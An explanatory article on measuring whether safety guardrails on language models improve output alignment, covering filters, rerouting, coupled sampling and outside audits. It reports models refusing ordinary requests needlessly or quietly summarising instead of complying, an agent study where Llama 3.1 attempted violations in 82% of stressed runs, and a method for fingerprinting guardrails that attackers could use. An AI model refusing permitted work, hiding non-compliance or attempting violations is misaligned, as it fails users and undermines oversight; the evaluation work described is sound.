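# How to establish whether safety guardrails improve the alignment of language model outputs

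## What it means for a guardrail to improve an output

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a piece of text, called the prompt. Companies train these models to decline some requests and to handle others with care. A guardrail is an instruction, filter or rewriting step added to the finished model to keep its outputs within stated bounds. A bank might add one to stop its customer chatbot from giving tax advice, and an AI company might add one to stop a model with strong programming skills from helping to write malware. An output is aligned if it meets a standard set in advance, such as an expert's label or a rubric for harm, and the alignment outcome is the score that records whether it does. A guardrail improves a model's outputs if more of them meet the standard with the guardrail than without it.

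A guardrail can change many outputs while leaving the number of aligned ones about the same. It can replace one good answer with another, or replace a good answer with a refusal when the model should have answered. Two sets of outputs are enough to count the changes, but counting improvements also requires a standard for judging which outputs are better.

### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest kind of guardrail is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every user's message. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025), in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, tested such instructions on a model that sorted résumés into high and low quality. One instruction was to disregard the applicant's name. Another listed marks of a good résumé, such as volunteering, foreign languages and military experience. Because the model reads the instruction with every prompt, any output can shift,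 including those nobody had complained about, and developers can't tell from a log when the instruction made a difference.

An input filter checks each prompt before it reaches the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. It describes early filters that estimated how improbable the text was, and later ones that use a second language model to infer the user's intent. When the filter flags a prompt, the user gets a stock refusal and the model writes nothing. Otherwise, the model receives the prompt unchanged and replies as it would without the filter.

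Output filters read the reply before the user sees it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a block replaces the response R with a safe response R′, such as a one-line apology. Output filters can catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent, but they usually add delay because they have to wait for something to read. Some guardrails instead inspect the model's internal activity while it writes, which typically requires access that customers of a commercial model lack.

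A guardrail can also replace the answer the model would have given, either by editing the reply (rewriting) or by sending the prompt to another model (rerouting). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which monitor requests to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk ones to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged requests for penetration testing or exploit generation may fall back to the older Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. The checks cover files, web results and memory as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. For the more capable Fable 5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes intentionally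 broad filters and a fallback Opus model with "strong safeguards of its own". A rerouted request may therefore end in a full answer, a weaker one or a refusal.

Developers sometimes reroute conversations to get a better answer, not to withhold anything. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. On Anthropic's service, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. One flag can therefore alter every later reply, and a test that sends single prompts would miss those changes.

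All of these measures leave the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged, whereas safety training changes them. OpenAI used both kinds of protection for GPT-5.3-Codex, training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and then putting classifiers around it. A tester can switch off only the classifiers and observe the base model, which here means the same model with its safety training but without the guardrail under test. The two layers can look alike from the outside. Anthropic explains in a billing guide for Fable 5 that the customer's software receives the label "refusal" for both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal, and only a further field identifies the classifier.

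A guardrail can also prevent harm that the model keeps attempting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that act through software tools, and counts attempted violations separately from those that took effect. Under one set of stressful conditions, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82%, while the rate of violations that took effect was 41%, so the controls around the model stopped half of the attempts. The controls made the whole system safer but did not improve the model's own behavior, so the improvement depends on the controls continuing to work.

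Wang and colleagues use "guardrail" only for external mechanisms and classify prompt-based defences separately, whereas the guardrails that Das Antar and colleagues tested are all instructions in a prompt. A definition that covers both is more useful for evaluation, because evaluators can test either kind the same way, by comparing outputs with and without it.

### Two potential outputs

For a given guardrail, each prompt has two potential outputs, the one the model would produce with the guardrail off and the one it would produce with the guardrail on. The idea comes from the statistics of cause and effect, where the usual term is potential outcomes. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new kind of surgery, she would have died after one year. Nobody can observe that second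 outcome, because she had only the standard treatment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, for which van Buuren cites Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), among others.

A guardrail in live use raises the same problem. When an input filter blocks a user's prompt, the user sees a refusal. Without the filter, the model might have written something harmful, refused on its own, or given a sound answer. Nobody finds out which, because the prompt never reached the model. Output filters are a partial exception because they withhold a reply the model has already written. A developer who keeps that reply has both outputs, although the user still sees only one.

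In a test, the tester can run both versions and compare the outputs. The experiment in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) did this for politeness. It paired each prompt with a rewritten version, one polite and one not, sent both simultaneously to GPT-4-Turbo over separate connections, and measured the length of the replies. To test a guardrail, the tester keeps the user's prompt the same and turns the guardrail on for one run and off for the other. Everything else has to stay the same too, which is why Das Antar and colleagues hold all other instructions in the system prompt fixed across their queries.

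Even a test that compares outputs with a guardrail on and off has two complications. First, models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies with nothing changed, and a single pair of runs gives only one sample from each side. Second, turning a guardrail "on" can mean many things. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that edit a prompt to change, say, a patient's gender. Many wordings could make that edit, and their effects may differ, so "the effect of gender" doesn't specify a single comparison. The same is true of "the effect of an instruction to avoid harmful content." A tester can measure the effect of one particular paragraph in the system prompt, or of one filter at one threshold, but needs further evidence to credit the result to guardrails of that type in general.

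### Change rate and guardrail effect

Write O(0) for a prompt's output with the guardrail off and O(1) for its output with the guardrail on. Let A be the alignment outcome, equal to 1 for an aligned output and 0 for a misaligned one. Over n prompts:

change rate = (number of prompts where O(1) differs from O(0)) ÷ n

guardrail effect = (sum over all prompts of A(O(1)) − A(O(0))) ÷ n

Each term in the second sum is +1 if the guardrail repairs the prompt's output, −1 if it spoils it, and 0 otherwise. The guardrail effect is therefore the number of outputs repaired minus the number spoiled, divided by n. Only discordant pairs contribute to the effect. These are prompts with an aligned output in one arm of the comparison and a misaligned output in the other.

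The effect cannot be larger than the change rate in either direction, because an unchanged output keeps its score. An improvement also cannot exceed the headroom, because a guardrail can repair only what the base model gets wrong. Within those limits, the change rate does not indicate the size of the effect, or even whether it is positive or negative.

Das Antar and colleagues observe that existing audits evaluate which outputs a guardrail affects, but not which guardrails meaningfully contribute to better alignment. They try to address this with a method that estimates each guardrail's contribution against expert labels. In AIhub's *Interview with Anindya Das Antar* (2026), the lead researcher adds that some guardrails introduce their own biases and steer decisions the wrong way.

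One of the audits they cite, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), provides the first kind of evidence. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 100 popular American television shows, then ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation classifier. It flagged about 18% of the generated scripts and 69% of the real ones. These figures don't measure how often the classifier was right to flag a script. The audit's closest equivalent to an outside standard is the shows' age ratings. The classifier flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, which suggests that many of the flags were excessive. But an age rating is a judgment about audiences, and nobody labelled each script by whether the system should have produced it.

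### One test, three headlines

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful and 800 ordinary, and runs each one with the guardrail off and then on. With it off, the model gives 40 misaligned outputs on the harmful prompts and 24 on the ordinary ones. The guardrail changes 130 outputs. Of these, 30 go from misaligned to aligned, all on harmful prompts. Another 28 go from aligned to misaligned, all needless refusals of ordinary prompts. The remaining 72 are aligned both times.

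| Alignment outcome, guardrail off → on | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts | All prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned → aligned | 160 | 748 | 908 |
| Misaligned → aligned | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Aligned → misaligned | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Misaligned → misaligned | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A developer could publish any of these headlines, and each would be true:

- The guardrail changed 13% of outputs (130 of 1,000).
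- Harmful answers fell from 20% to 5% (from 40 of 200 to 10 of 200).
- Overall alignment rose by 0.2 percentage points (from 936 aligned outputs to 938).

The 13% is the change rate. Of the 130 changed outputs, 72 were fine both before and after, and the rate would still be 13% if there had been 28 repairs and 30 needless refusals instead of 30 repairs and 28 needless refusals. With 130 changes and a headroom of 64 misaligned outputs, the guardrail effect could have been anything from −13 points, if every change had made a good output bad, to +6.4 points, if the guardrail had repaired every bad output.

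The guardrail reduced the rate of misaligned outputs from 20% to 5%, but only for the harmful prompts. On the other 800 of the 1,000 prompts, misaligned outputs rose from 24 to 52, or from 3% to 6.5%. Someone who runs a service for ordinary customers may care more about that increase than about the results on harmful prompts.

The guardrail effect over the whole set is 0.2 points, a net gain of 2 in 1,000, because the guardrail repaired 30 outputs and spoiled 28. This figure counts every output, but netting the two groups makes a guardrail that flipped 58 verdicts look almost inert. It also depends on the mix of prompts the tester chose, and on a score under which a needless refusal is exactly as bad as a harmful answer. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is worse than ten needless refusals could look at the same table and call the guardrail a clear success. A net difference of two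 outputs is also small enough that chance alone might produce it.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter named Jev on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model answered 349 of 520 requests without the filter and 2 with it. On the unsafe prompts in a second collection, XSTest, the number answered fell from 178 of 200 to 15. Drops this large leave little doubt that the filter blocks harmful requests. The study also ran safe prompts, and the filter accounted for most of the refusals on those. Any overall figure would depend on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts.

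*AgentGuard* (2026) gives a fuller accounting for a guardrail on coding agents, which are models that write and run software. Three reviewers classified the guardrail's effect on each of 300 executions, compared with the same agent without it. They counted 129 safety gains, in which the guardrail prevented an abnormal action, and 32 adverse effects. The other 139 executions were neutral. In 25 of the adverse cases the agent failed to finish harmless work, in 6 it misbehaved in a way it had not without the guardrail, and in one it did both. Gains exceeded losses by 97 in 300, a much larger surplus than the 2 in 1,000 of the invented example. But in 29 of the gains, the agent also dropped some harmless work that it could have completed. If the standard requires an execution to be both safe and complete, those 29 fail with or without the guardrail, and the surplus falls to 68.

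When a guardrail reroutes flagged prompts to another model, the tester must also decide whether that model's answers count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes this problem in attempts to measure Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts. Through the programming interface, flagged prompts were refused unless the customer had turned on the fallback. The same filter therefore had two "on" conditions, and the testing firm Vals AI published scores for both. These tests measure ability with legitimate questions, so any refusal is needless. On the firm's overall index, the choice made little difference, with a score of 75.14% when fallback answers were included and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the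 score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

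## Detecting which outputs a guardrail changes

The operator of a guarded system can find the changed outputs more easily than anyone else, because the operator can read the guardrail's decisions and switch it off.

### Logs and replay

A filter's operator can log its decision on every prompt. For an input filter, this log alone puts an upper limit on the share of replies the filter changes, because unflagged prompts reach the model unchanged. A filter that flags 3% of prompts changes at most 3% of replies. The true figure may be lower, since the model might have refused some of the flagged prompts anyway. The operator can collect the same log before deployment by running the filter in shadow mode, in which it records its decisions but doesn't block anything.

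An instruction in the system prompt leaves no log of which outputs it changed, so the developer has to replay stored prompts with and without the instruction to find out. The replay produces both potential outputs for each prompt.

For a replay to be useful, the developer has to store the model's full input and settings and restore them in both runs. The input includes the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents or search results, as well as the user's last message. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

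Both runs should also take place at about the same time, on the same version of the model. Companies change their models without notice, so a developer who saves money by comparing last month's logged replies, written with the guardrail on, with new replies written with it off may attribute the effects of a model change to the guardrail. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one group of Israel-related pages rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, with no announced change.

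Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts because the user's later messages respond to the original replies and may make no sense after different ones. For example, a user who gets a refusal might rephrase the question or leave. A replay can therefore show how the guardrail changes the next reply, but not how the conversation would have continued.

### What counts as a change

Two replies can differ in their wording, in their meaning, or in whether they answer the request. A tester has to choose which of these differences to count, and that choice can move the measured share of changed outputs from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

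Differences in wording are the easiest to count. A program can check whether two texts are identical, or compute their edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. But unless the replies are very short, almost every pair differs somewhere, with or without a guardrail.

Detecting differences in meaning requires a judge, unless the task has a fixed set of answers. In the résumé test of Das Antar and colleagues, every reply amounts to "high quality" or "low quality", and the researchers suggest assigning these labels by keyword matching or similar rules. The change rate is then the share of résumés whose label changes. Open-ended text can't be labelled this way. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences from the Llama 3 model with sentences from a version trained to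 follow instructions. In two of the pairs, the meaning changed without either version refusing. One version described an Egyptian sportsman as a weightlifter and the other as a squash player. The two versions also gave different but correct facts about a species of moth.

Most filters only block, so counting the answers that turn into refusals is a suitable way to measure what they change. In the test of the Jev filter described earlier, the model alone did not answer 171 of 520 harmful requests. A filter that blocked all 520 would change the wording of every reply, because its stock message differs from the model's own refusals, but it would turn only 349 answers into refusals. The same measure would be useless for an instruction to disregard an applicant's name, because it would show a change rate of zero even if the instruction flipped a third of the labels.

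Recognising a refusal also takes work. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia and identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, they had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases. They also had to catch error codes that OpenAI had not documented. In the first GPT-4.1 run, 103 of the 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason, so they later began retrying those requests with shorter passages.

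Some replies did not do what the user asked but contained no explicit refusal. The model summarised the passage, removed the unpleasant parts or stopped partway through. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues did not count such replies in their refusal rate. When they sent GPT-4.1 the page on abortion 100 times, it refused explicitly 88 times and failed to comply without saying so the other 12 times. The refusal rate for that page is 88% if only explicit refusals count, or 100% if every failure to comply counts.

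Since the choice of measure matters this much, testers should make it before they see the results. Reporting changes in both wording and labels takes little extra work once the runs exist, and it shows differences that wording alone would miss. Two instructions might both change nearly all the wording, while one changes 2% of the labels and the other changes 40%.

### Chance variation and the placebo run

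Some differences between a run with the guardrail off and a run with it on come from the randomness in the model's choice of words. To see how many, a tester can do a placebo run, which is a second run with the guardrail still off and everything else the same.

Chance variation differs a good deal between systems. Dai and colleagues found that for 5.55% of pages, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a passage in some rounds and repeated it in others. The figure was 1.99% for GPT-5 and 0.22% for DeepSeek in English. The rounds were weeks apart, so these figures mix chance with real changes to the models. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation classifiers five times on each transcript and saw few differences. Most of the differences added or removed a secondary category of harm without changing the overall verdict of safe or unsafe.

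Testers can remove most of the randomness by having the model always pick its most probable next word. But few services run their models this way, so testers would be measuring a system unlike the ones most people use. There is also some evidence that this setting makes the replies worse.

Subtracting the placebo disagreement rate from the guardrail disagreement rate does not give the guardrail's effect, and can hide a large change completely. If replies disagree on 12% of prompts between the guardrail-on and guardrail-off runs, and on 5% in the placebo comparison, the guardrail does not necessarily account for the remaining 7%.

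Suppose a model answers a prompt acceptably 50% of the time without the guardrail and 90% of the time with it. In two independent runs without the guardrail, exactly one reply is acceptable 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. If one of the runs uses the guardrail, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50%. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives zero, although the guardrail has raised the share of acceptable replies by 40 percentage points. This happens whenever the model answers acceptably half the time without the guardrail, however much the guardrail changes that share.

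More generally, if p is the chance of an acceptable reply without the guardrail and q the chance with it, the subtraction gives

(q − p) × (1 − 2p)

instead of q − p. The second factor shrinks the answer, and it is negative when the model already gives acceptable replies more than half the time.

| Acceptable replies, guardrail off → on | Placebo disagreement | On/off disagreement | Result of subtracting | Actual change |
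|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% → 50% | 18% | 50% | +32 points | +40 points |
| 50% → 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 | +40 points |
| 50% → 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | +50 points |
| 70% → 90% | 42% | 34% | −8 points | +20 points |

A second placebo comparison, between two runs with the guardrail on, partly fixes this. Subtracting the average of the two placebo rates from the on/off disagreement leaves exactly (q − p)². In the 50% to 90% example, the placebo rates are 50% and 18%, their average is 34%, and the remainder is 16%, which is 0.4 squared. The result is zero only if the guardrail didn't change the chance of an acceptable reply. However, it doesn't show whether that chance rose or fell, and squaring makes small changes close to zero.

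The better remedy is to run each prompt many times in both conditions and compare the shares of acceptable replies. With 20 runs per condition, the example prompt would give about 10 acceptable replies without the guardrail and 18 with it, a difference of 40 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is 13 points, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 6 points.

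A tester who only wants the average effect over a large set of prompts can run each prompt once with the guardrail and once without, because chance differences in the two directions cancel out. Finding which prompts the guardrail affects requires repeated runs, and even then some prompts will show a gap by chance. If the threshold for calling a prompt "changed" lets through 5% of unaffected prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts can produce 50 false positives. To estimate how many to expect, the tester can use the placebo run again, applying the same threshold to two sets of guardrail-off runs and counting the prompts that cross it.

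Cost is the main obstacle. One pass through the Wikipedia pages cost Dai and colleagues about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. They estimate that repeating every query could cost a hundred times as much, so they sent each page once per round and repeated only a few that looked interesting. After GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose in September 2025, they ran four pages 100 times each. They got 88 explicit refusals for "Abortion", 100 for "History of abortion" and none for "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page.

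The fourth page, "Anti-abortion movements", had never been refused in the regular rounds, but GPT-4.1 now refused it 75 times. A page with a 75% chance of refusal would go three rounds without one less than 2% of the time, so GPT-4.1 had probably become stricter about it. With only one further run, there would have been a one-in-four chance of missing this change.

### Reusing the random numbers

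Repeated sampling averages out the randomness. Coupled generation uses the same randomness for the runs with and without the guardrail, so their outputs are identical until the guardrail changes one.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the reply it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a way of drawing called the Gumbel-max method:

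chosen token = the token t with the largest value of log D(t) + U(t)

D(t) is the probability the model gives to token t. U(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which can be computed as −log(−log V), where V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With Gumbel noise, the sampler chooses each token t with probability exactly D(t). All the randomness in the reply comes from the U values, so once they are fixed, the rest of the computation is deterministic.

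To compare a guardrail on and off, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt with the guardrail off. At each position, draw the noise values, choose the token with the highest total, and save the noise.
2. Run the prompt again with the guardrail on. The model calculates new probabilities, which may or may not differ from the old ones.
3. At each position, add the saved noise for that position to the new log probabilities and choose the highest total.
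4. Continue to the end of the reply, then look for the first token at which the two replies differ.

Suppose the model is about to begin its reply with either "Sure" or "Sorry". With the guardrail off, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and their noise values are 0.1 and 0.3. Adding each noise value to the natural log of its probability gives −0.41 for "Sure" and −0.62 for "Sorry", so the reply begins with "Sure", which has the higher total. The noise values stay the same when the guardrail is on. If the guardrail leaves the probabilities unchanged, the reply still begins with "Sure". If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the totals become −0.59 and −0.39, and the reply begins with "Sorry".

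Moving the probability of "Sure" in the other direction, to 0.7, could not have changed the choice, whatever the noise. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. The sampler keeps its original token unless another token's probability increases relative to that of the original.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) works out how coupling affects disagreement when a reply can only be one of two tokens. For the prompt that goes from 50% acceptable to 90%, independent runs disagree 50% of the time. The reply with the guardrail is better in 45% of all pairs and worse in 5%. Coupled runs disagree 40% of the time, and when they do, the guardrail's reply is always better. A coupled placebo run never disagrees with the original, so there is no background disagreement to subtract.

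Coupling also reduces the number of runs needed. In the same example, the variance of the difference between the two scores is 0.34 with independent runs and 0.24 with coupled ones, so the tester needs 29% fewer runs for the same precision. If the guardrail moved the share only from 50% to 55%, the saving would be about 90%. In practice the savings are smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama model on multiple-choice questions in computer science and needed 40% fewer samples to reach a given error. For more closely related models, the saving reached 75%.

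In another experiment from the same paper, six models answered 500 questions from real users, and GPT-4o judged which of two replies was better. One compressed version of Llama tied with closely related models between 11% and 24% more often when the models shared the random noise used to sample words than when each model used its own. Some of the preferences recorded with independent noise were therefore due to chance in the sampling.

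Neither paper tested guardrails. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models, while Chatzi and colleagues altered a word partway through a reply. The method applies most naturally to instructions in a system prompt, which keep the same model and shift its probabilities. It adds little for a filter that only blocks, because the log already records which prompts the filter left alone. For a guardrail that reroutes prompts to another model, the benefit depends on how similar the models are. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that when the models were very different, the models' scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling was no better than independent runs. The standard method also requires both models to use the same token vocabulary.

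#### Logged replies

Companies don't normally save the noise used to generate the replies in their logs. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise values consistent with a logged reply. At each position, the procedure draws a winning total (score plus noise) and assigns it to the token the model chose. It then draws a lower total for every other token. Subtracting the model's original scores from these totals leaves noise values that would have produced the logged text, and a changed model can then write its version with the same noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same reply, so this gives a sample of the possible alternative replies.

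Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of edits to a model. One edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome, and they tested it on sentences that began with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. Very few of these were about museums, so the edited model should have reproduced them almost exactly. Instead, the edit distance was between 10% and 15%, even with the most precise editing technique they tried. On sentences that mentioned the Louvre in Paris, the edited model replaced Paris with Rome in 54.6% of cases and otherwise kept Paris. The same kind of test could show whether an instruction about medical advice also changes replies about cooking.

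#### Limits of the coupling

The tester needs the probabilities for every token and control over the sampler. A company has both for its own models, and anyone can get them for a model with published weights. Customers of a commercial model generally can't supply the noise, and setting the same random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, may not be an adequate substitute. Chatzi and colleagues warn that one seed isn't enough when the two inputs differ in length, so they save the generator's state at every position, which takes far less memory than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary.

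After the first different token, the two runs are no longer comparable in the same way, because the model calculates each later token from text that now differs. Even a harmless change of wording can lead to very different replies. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, and continued with the same noise. The next sentence was the same in both versions, but by the end Lyra had lost her crew and her family, while Maeve was kissing a long-lost sailor.

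Across 4,000 altered replies, reusing the noise kept the continuation closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not identical to it. The position of the first difference is therefore more informative than the total amount of different text, because it marks where the guardrail first affected the choice. Later differences may just result from that first change.

Coupled runs can also miss changes. A guardrail may shift the probabilities without changing which token is chosen under one set of noise values, so a tester still needs several sets. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model already produced. This bias towards "no change" helps remove chance differences, but it also makes a low coupled change rate weaker evidence that the guardrail has little effect. Common settings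 that exclude improbable tokens remove the guarantee of counterfactual stability, although Chatzi and colleagues found that replies still stayed closer to the original.

A deeper difficulty is that Gumbel noise is only one way to couple two runs. Suppose the first token decides whether a reply is a full answer, a hedged answer or a refusal, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% without the guardrail and 20%, 40% and 40% with it. Under the Gumbel-max method, the guardrail changes about 27% of replies, and 13% of all replies go from a full answer to a refusal.

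Another standard sampler lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a single random number lands. With the options in the order refusal, hedged answer, full answer, this sampler changes 40% of replies and never turns a full answer into a refusal. In each condition, the two samplers produce exactly the same shares of full answers, hedged answers and refusals.

No experiment on the outputs can decide between the two couplings. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Testers can therefore measure the refusal rate with and without a guardrail, but whether a particular user would have received a full answer without it depends partly on an assumption about the sampler. Testers who report a coupled change rate should say which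 coupling they used.

### Audits without a switch

Researchers outside the company usually can't turn the guardrail off or see its log. Instead, they send many inputs to the proprietary software and draw conclusions from its outputs, a method that Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* calls an algorithm audit.

The example in that article is the television study by Mahomed and colleagues, which is now dated because it examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a script of one *Game of Thrones* episode, it declined and displayed a red warning about its usage policies.

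The flag rates given earlier show that OpenAI's moderation classifier would intervene on a lot of ordinary television. The rate was much higher for real scripts than for generated ones, which suggests the models were already writing tamer scripts than the professionals. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) proposes as an explanation that GPT-4 may moderate its content as it writes. But a script that a model writes from a synopsis could differ from the broadcast version for many other reasons, and the researchers had no version of GPT-4 without moderation training to compare. The scripts also weren't labeled, so the audit can't show whether the flags were an improvement.

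#### Watching refusals over time

Detecting changes in a company's policy requires repeated audits, so Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which runs the same audit every two weeks. It covers 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which surveys US public opinion, and 20 that researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, saved a fixed version of each and translated them into Chinese. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page, and sent the text directly to OpenAI's moderation classifier. Because the prompts never change, any lasting shift in the replies must come from a change the company made.

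Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation classifier flagged 2.4% of the pages. The increase in refusals about Israel appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or the classifier. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, but the rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the 100-fold reruns were on GPT-4.1. The evidence for a shift is therefore much stronger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5.

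An audit of this kind can show when outputs changed but not why, because a new filter, a revised instruction and an update to the model itself would all look the same from outside. The refusal rates are also an imperfect comparison between models. GPT-5 more often offers a summary or a censored version instead of refusing, and the researchers don't count these as refusals, so some of its lower rate may come from refusing in a less recognisable way. Length accounts for another part of the gap, since it was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and only 5.2% of GPT-5's.

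The audit records what the guardrails changed but doesn't measure whether the changes improved alignment, because nobody labelled the pages according to whether a model should repeat them. Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because they expected little of it to deserve moderation, so most refusals look needless. Some clearly do, such as the classifier's flag for violence on an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Others are debatable. GPT-5 objected to "detailed medical instructions or dosages" in the page on medical abortion. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, which complies with Chinese law as the researchers understand it but would be unacceptable in a history class.

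#### Moderating therapists

Kim and colleagues did have labels. They asked whether moderation systems would prevent a chatbot from discussing the subjects that come up in therapy. They ran 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people (154 high quality and 104 low quality) through OpenAI's moderation classifier, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Each system classified each transcript five times, and they used its majority verdict.

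OpenAI's classifier flagged 2%, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Since giving advice is a normal part of counselling, the high rate comes more from what the category covers than from any danger in the sessions.

Two of the researchers had labelled the transcripts for harm. They both labelled the first 25 and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), then divided up the rest. Against these labels, OpenAI's classifier caught 9% of the harmful material, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. But Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful items it flags and the share of harmless items it passes, was 0.51. That implies it also flagged about 33% of the harmless items, so its flags carried almost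 no information about harm.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The published accuracy implies that OpenAI's classifier flagged 9% of harmful items and about 3% of harmless ones, so its overall flag rate should fall between those two figures, but the reported rate is 2%. The flag rates and accuracy scores probably count different units, perhaps whole transcripts in one case and single therapist responses in the other. Even so, the classifiers' detection rates are too low for this to change the conclusion that they perform poorly.

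The more important limitation for evaluating guardrails is that people wrote all the transcripts, so the study shows only how often these classifiers would intervene if a chatbot talked like the counsellors. A real chatbot would say other things, and its training would already have removed some of the harmful ones. Kim and colleagues also didn't examine what would replace a blocked reply, and a curt refusal to someone in distress could be worse than the reply it replaced.

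#### Identifying the guardrail

Outsiders could learn more from an audit if they knew which guardrail a company used. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying it. Guardrails make characteristic mistakes, so the method compares a system's pattern of refusals with that of a known guardrail. The paper focuses mainly on attackers, who could tailor their attempts to a guardrail once they had identified it, but an auditor could use the same information.

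Researchers tried to recognise four published guardrails, WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, they built 11 test systems, one without an added guardrail and ten each with a different guardrail. When the guardrail checked the user's input, the method identified every system correctly. The test was small, though, and they built all the systems themselves. The method's ability to tell guardrails apart is also fairly fragile. When the researchers removed one of its components, it tended to report Llama Guard 3 in a system that had only WildGuard.

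Identifying a guardrail shows that it, or a modified version of it, is active. An auditor could then download the published version and run it on prompts of their choice, which is nearly as informative as having the operator's log. They still wouldn't know the company's threshold or modifications, or what the model would have written without the filter. Das Antar and colleagues judge that audits are still of limited use for choosing between guardrails, even when combined with this kind of detection.

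## Measuring whether a changed output is better aligned

Once testers know which outputs a guardrail changed, they have to score them. Most guardrails do better on some standards than on others, so a developer who picks the standard after seeing the results can usually find one that shows an improvement.

### Where the standard comes from

Experts can supply the standard by labelling each case with the correct output, as in the résumé test of Das Antar and colleagues. Expert labels can capture judgments that nobody has managed to write down as rules, but they are expensive, and experts often disagree.

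When the model's output is a prediction, testers can check it against records of what happened, such as whether a defendant reoffended. These records don't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. However, they exist for few tasks, take years to collect, and contain errors, for instance when the police don't catch a defendant who reoffended.

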